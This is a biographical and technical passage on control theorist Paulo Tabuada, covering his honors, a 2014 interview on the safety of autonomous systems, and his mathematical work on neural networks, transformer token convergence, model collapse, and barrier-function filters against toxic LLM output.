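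In November 2016 Tabuada became an IEEE Fellow, in the class of 2017, "for contributions to cyber-physical systems", a description that could cover nearly everything he has published since his thesis. Each year IEEE may promote at most one in a thousand of its voting members to this grade. The 2017 class had 299 people (IEEE, 2017). Four were from UCLA Samueli, the university's engineering school, including Ostrovsky from the 2011 security project.

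UCLA made him the first holder of the Vijay K. Dhir chair in July 2017.

Tabuada received two more honors in 2019. In August, he, Xu, Grizzle and Ames won the Best New Application Paper Award of *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering* for their work on combining lane keeping with cruise control. UCLA lists it as an award of the IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, making it a rare recognition from outside control theory. In September, the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) approved him as one of 25 new Fellows, including Pappas. IFAC (2019) described the award as recognizing "outstanding and extraordinary contributions" by engineers, scientists, technical leaders or educators. IFAC's list of Fellows has no individual citations for that class.

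The two paper awards are the most informative of these honors because they were given for particular results, while the others mainly reflect his standing among control researchers.

### Present positions

Tabuada became an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in October 2010, and by 2019 he chaired HSCC's steering committee. In 2024 he gave a plenary lecture on deep learning at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control.

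He co-chaired the program committee of the 2026 International Conference on Neuro-Symbolic Systems, at the University of Southern California. In 2027 he is due to give a keynote at ADHS, a conference on hybrid systems, in L'Aquila, where Pola teaches. He chairs the program committee of the 2027 Conference on Decision and Control in Lisbon.

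## What has he said and published about the safety of AI?

In April 2014 Tabuada gave an interview on the safety of autonomous systems to Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence. Tabuada's later work on AI consists mainly of mathematical papers about neural networks.

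### The 2014 interview

Muehlhauser asked whether engineers' ability to make systems more autonomous would outpace their ability to show that those systems are safe. Tabuada answered that this was already happening. He said people could build large, complex systems without understanding the basic principles that would keep them safe. He did not expect formal verification to close the gap, because engineers can write software in so many ways that no technique can verify every design. He thought synthesis had the best chance of scaling up, since it can be limited to the kinds of design it can handle.

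The drawback is that some good designs are ruled out. Tabuada compared this to building with brick or timber, where engineers understand the same trade-off well.

His example of a "conservative" design was a timed automaton, a finite-state program with timers. It can compare a timer, or the difference between two timers, only with a constant. A self-driving car with such software could act when a delay passes a threshold, but not when the average of several delays does.

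Suppose an engineer wants the car to slow down when its last three sensor delays average more than 100 milliseconds. The automaton cannot compute the average, but it can slow the car when any one delay exceeds 100. This rule is safe because an average above 100 requires at least one delay above 100, but it sometimes slows the car unnecessarily. For example, it would slow the car after delays of 60, 60 and 130 milliseconds, which average only 83.

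Tabuada expected that researchers would soon discover a few synthesis techniques that guarantee the safety of highly autonomous systems, even if the resulting designs were somewhat conservative.

### How the forecast has fared

Self-driving cars are the obvious test, and in 2026 the public evidence for their safety is mostly statistical. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a difference of 55, which implies that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

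The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, studied about 50 million of the driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The data came from four cities between 2021 and 2024, and Waymo had the higher crash rate in one of them, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

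This is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that the cars are safer than human drivers on most of the roads they use. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Even 270 million miles are too few to conclude much about deaths, which occur on American roads a little more than once per 100 million miles. Waymo says it also puts its software through a safety review, but that doesn't prove the software is safe either.

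A guarantee from synthesis covers only the model and the specification it started from. An engineer can write "stay two seconds behind the car in front" as an inequality, but nobody can write down which arrays of camera pixels show a pedestrian, so a car's perception software learns this from examples. A synthesized controller could brake for every pedestrian the software reports and still hit one the software misses. So the forecast was too optimistic. Twelve years later, no synthesis technique guarantees the safety of a whole self-driving car.

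Tabuada has a good defense, though. He predicted a few techniques, not a method for everything, and for parts of a car they arrived quickly. The barrier functions for cruise control and lane keeping, published in 2016, come with a proof that holds as long as the measurements and equations are accurate. Waymo has also accepted a restriction, although it limits the roads its cars use and not the form of the software. A crash record covers only the software that was in use at the time, so a company that changes its software has to argue again that the new version is as safe, whereas a proof can be completed before the car is driven.

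### Neural networks as control systems

Since 2020, Tabuada has studied the mathematics of neural networks, the part of a self-driving car that learns and that his methods could not specify. His first collaborator on this was Bahman Gharesifard, a mathematician at Queen's University in Canada. Tabuada reviewed the field in his plenary lecture at the 2024 Conference on Decision and Control, which became a survey, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026).

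A neural network passes a list of numbers z through a series of layers. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction:

z(k+1) = z(k) + w Σ(W(k) z(k)).

Here W(k) is a matrix of weights, w is a small number, and Σ applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each entry. A computer solves the differential equation dz/dt = Σ(W(t)z) in this way, taking steps of length w. The layers therefore correspond to moments in time, and the weights to the control input.

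Training then becomes an unusual control problem, because a single schedule of weights has to take every example from its own starting point to its own correct answer. This is like using one recorded sequence of steering commands to park a thousand cars, each in a different space.

Tabuada and Gharesifard proved that this is possible if the activation function satisfies a quadratic differential equation. The commonly used tanh function does, since its derivative is 1 − tanh². With enough layers, the network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. It needs 2m + 1 neurons per layer, where m is the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is larger. A network with three inputs and three outputs therefore needs seven neurons per layer, one fewer than an earlier result required.

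The error can be small everywhere in the region, and not just on average, which is what a safety argument would need. But the theorem says only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. (UCLA also lists a published correction to the paper.)

### Consensus in transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves every token towards a weighted average of the tokens, and a normalization step rescales the results to keep the tokens on a sphere. In *Consensus Is All You Get*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2025) again treated the layers as time and proved that the tokens converge. Control theorists call this consensus and know it from robots that meet by steering towards one another.

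In many language models attention is causal, meaning that a token takes account only of itself and earlier tokens. The first token then has nothing to follow, and in the simplest case it stays put. If a second token sits at an angle θ from it and gives it the weight a, then

dθ/dt = −a sin θ.

Since *a* never falls below some positive value, the angle shrinks to zero unless the second token starts exactly opposite the first. The third token then follows the first two, and so on through the text.

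The general proofs need assumptions about the "value matrix", which transforms the tokens before attention averages them, and about the number of "heads", or parallel copies of attention. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2024), in *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers*, covered these cases, among others:

| Attention | Heads | Value matrix | Where the tokens start | Result |
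|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any number | Identity (no change) | Within one hemisphere | They meet at one point |
| Causal | Any number | Identity | Almost anywhere | They meet at the first token |
| Causal | One | Constant and symmetric, with a single largest eigenvalue | Within one of two fixed hemispheres | They meet at one point |
| Causal | One | Symmetric, changing with depth | Within a hemisphere set by the matrix | They gather in a moving cluster |

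All four cases leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and describe what happens as the number of layers grows without limit.

The team tested the result on two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, by feeding their output back in as input. Across 100 random prompts of 200 tokens each, the tokens converged with or without the feed-forward layers, and with trained or random weights. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues also passed the survey's opening sentence through GPT-2 XL. The output was garbled but varied after one pass, and by the fourth it was just the word "The" repeated.

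The result is mainly a warning about building much deeper language models, since a model in ordinary use makes only one pass through its layers. The lay summary of *Consensus Is All You Get* warns that a transformer with too few layers does not use the context properly and one with too many ignores the prompt.

In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) added the missing feed-forward layers to the equations. They proved that feed-forward layers above a threshold strength can gather the tokens near any chosen point, whatever the attention matrices are. They also simulated a value matrix that rotates every token by 90 degrees. The proofs above do not cover this matrix because it is not symmetric, and the tokens did not cluster when the feed-forward layers were weak. In the deployed models they examined, some layers were above the threshold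 and others were below it. Consensus therefore probably depends more on the weights than the experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo suggested.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models may also degenerate from one generation to the next, because their output ends up on the web and then in the training data of later models. Tabuada and his co-authors, including Marchi and Soatto, analyzed this loop in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024).

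Their model picks from a finite list of outputs. A temperature setting, T, raises each output's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. If two outputs have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 55% and 45%. Each new output joins the training data, and the model retrains.

At low temperature the most likely output becomes more likely in every round, until one or a few outputs dominate. At high temperature some outputs may disappear, and the rest become equally likely. In both cases the information in the original data is lost. The proof uses the gap between the largest and smallest probabilities as a Lyapunov function. In the example the original data have a gap of 0.2, and the model's output has a gap of about 0.38 at the low temperature and 0.1 at the high one. The data can stay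 near where they began only at a temperature of exactly 1, and only under favorable assumptions about the training errors.

The decay may be very slow, because each new output has less effect as the data set grows. In the example with a temperature of 2, the data set has to grow about fourfold, entirely from generated outputs, before the gap halves.

Marchi and colleagues proved that a limited supply of outside data in each round does not prevent the decay, but they did not say how much data would prevent it. They predicted that the internet will eventually become useless for training unless someone preserves a copy from before generative models.

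Later research supports the basic worry. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but including enough real data can ease it. Researchers disagree about how much is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable with a high share of real data, but also a proof that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the harmful share of synthetic data as low as 0.1%. Some of this disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse", which can be that a model gets steadily worse or only that it stops improving as the data grow.

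One popular remedy is to keep all the old data and add the synthetic data to it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that this cannot improve performance from round to round. Marchi and colleagues also keep the old data in the training set, and their model still degenerates at any temperature other than 1. Keeping the old data is therefore not enough if generated outputs eventually far outnumber it and the sampling is biased.

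### Keeping language models from toxic text

In December 2025 Tabuada's group applied barrier functions to language models. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) begins with a complaint much like the one from 2014, that progress had been so fast that it overshadowed safety concerns. "Going rogue" here means producing toxic text, not escaping human control.

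They used the continuous-time model of a transformer, this time with feed-forward layers, and changed the architecture so that a controller steers the first token, which serves as a one-token prefix to the prompt. Leaving out the terms that keep tokens on the normalized surface, the equations are

dy₁/dt = u for the first token,

dyᵢ/dt = attention + feed-forward for the others.

The last token matters most, because the model predicts the next word from it. A classifier scores the toxicity of the text so far plus the predicted word, and the barrier function h is the highest allowed score minus that score.

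The controller cannot change h directly. It sets the first token's velocity, the first token's position affects the last token's velocity through attention, and only then does the score change. Silvestre and colleagues therefore applied the barrier condition twice. They defined h₁ = dh/dt + α(h) and required

dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁(h₁),

where α₁ is another increasing function that is zero at zero. This keeps h₁ from going negative, which in turn keeps h from going negative.

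The controller must also be able to push the last token in whatever direction safety requires. It can do this if the determinant of a matrix built from the model's weights is not zero. The determinant is a real analytic function of the weights, and it is not zero for one simple choice of them, in which every token gets equal attention, so it can be zero only for a negligible set of weights. The other main condition is that the toxicity score must not be flat at the edge of the safe set, because a flat score would give the controller no direction in which to push. They therefore concluded that steering the first token is enough for almost every choice of attention weights.

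The argument has a gap because it shows only that almost all weights work for any one arrangement of the tokens, while the guarantee needs weights that work for every arrangement at once. Normalization confines the first token to a bounded surface, which limits its pull on the last token. If the feed-forward layers drive the last token towards toxic text faster than the first token can pull it back from any position, no controller can prevent this, however quickly it moves the first token. The conclusion can hold only where the first token's pull is strong enough, and the paper does not state this condition.

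The paper is also purely theoretical, with no experiments to show how much toxic text the method would stop or how much it would alter ordinary text, and it leaves the design of the controller to later work. Real transformers have a finite number of separate layers, and a developer would have to add the steerable token to them. Long prompts would make steering harder. In the equal-attention case, the first token's influence on the last is a hundred times weaker in a prompt of 10,000 tokens than in one of 100. The guarantee applies to the classifier's score, so toxic text that the classifier misses would count as safe.

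In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) built a simpler filter that works on existing models. After the model computes probabilities for the next token, the filter rules out every token that would bring the text's score below γ times its current value. With a score of 0.5 and γ = 0.8, for example, the next token must keep the score at 0.4 or higher.

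They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with a classifier that scores how positive a text is. The prompts were 50 openings of Reddit comments that the unfiltered model had continued in a neutral or negative way. Another language model then graded the results:

| Setting | Positivity (0 to 1) | Naturalness (0 to 1) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
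| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

At γ = 1 the filter never lets the score fall, and one sample text ended in a string of hashtags. The filter can also block a sentence that opens with an insult and ends with a compliment, so Miyaoka and Inoue added a version that looks several tokens ahead.

Their filter is the more practical of the two because it needs only the model's probabilities and a classifier. Silvestre and colleagues' controller would act earlier, inside the model. It might disturb the text less, but nobody can tell without experiments. The 2026 survey presents both as ways to align a model while it runs, without the expense of retraining it.

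A search of the MIRI interview, his faculty page and the survey found no statement by Tabuada on AI regulation or on extreme risks such as human extinction. The closest statement is a warning in the 2025 paper about bots that use language models to produce harmful text on a large scale and manipulate opinion online.
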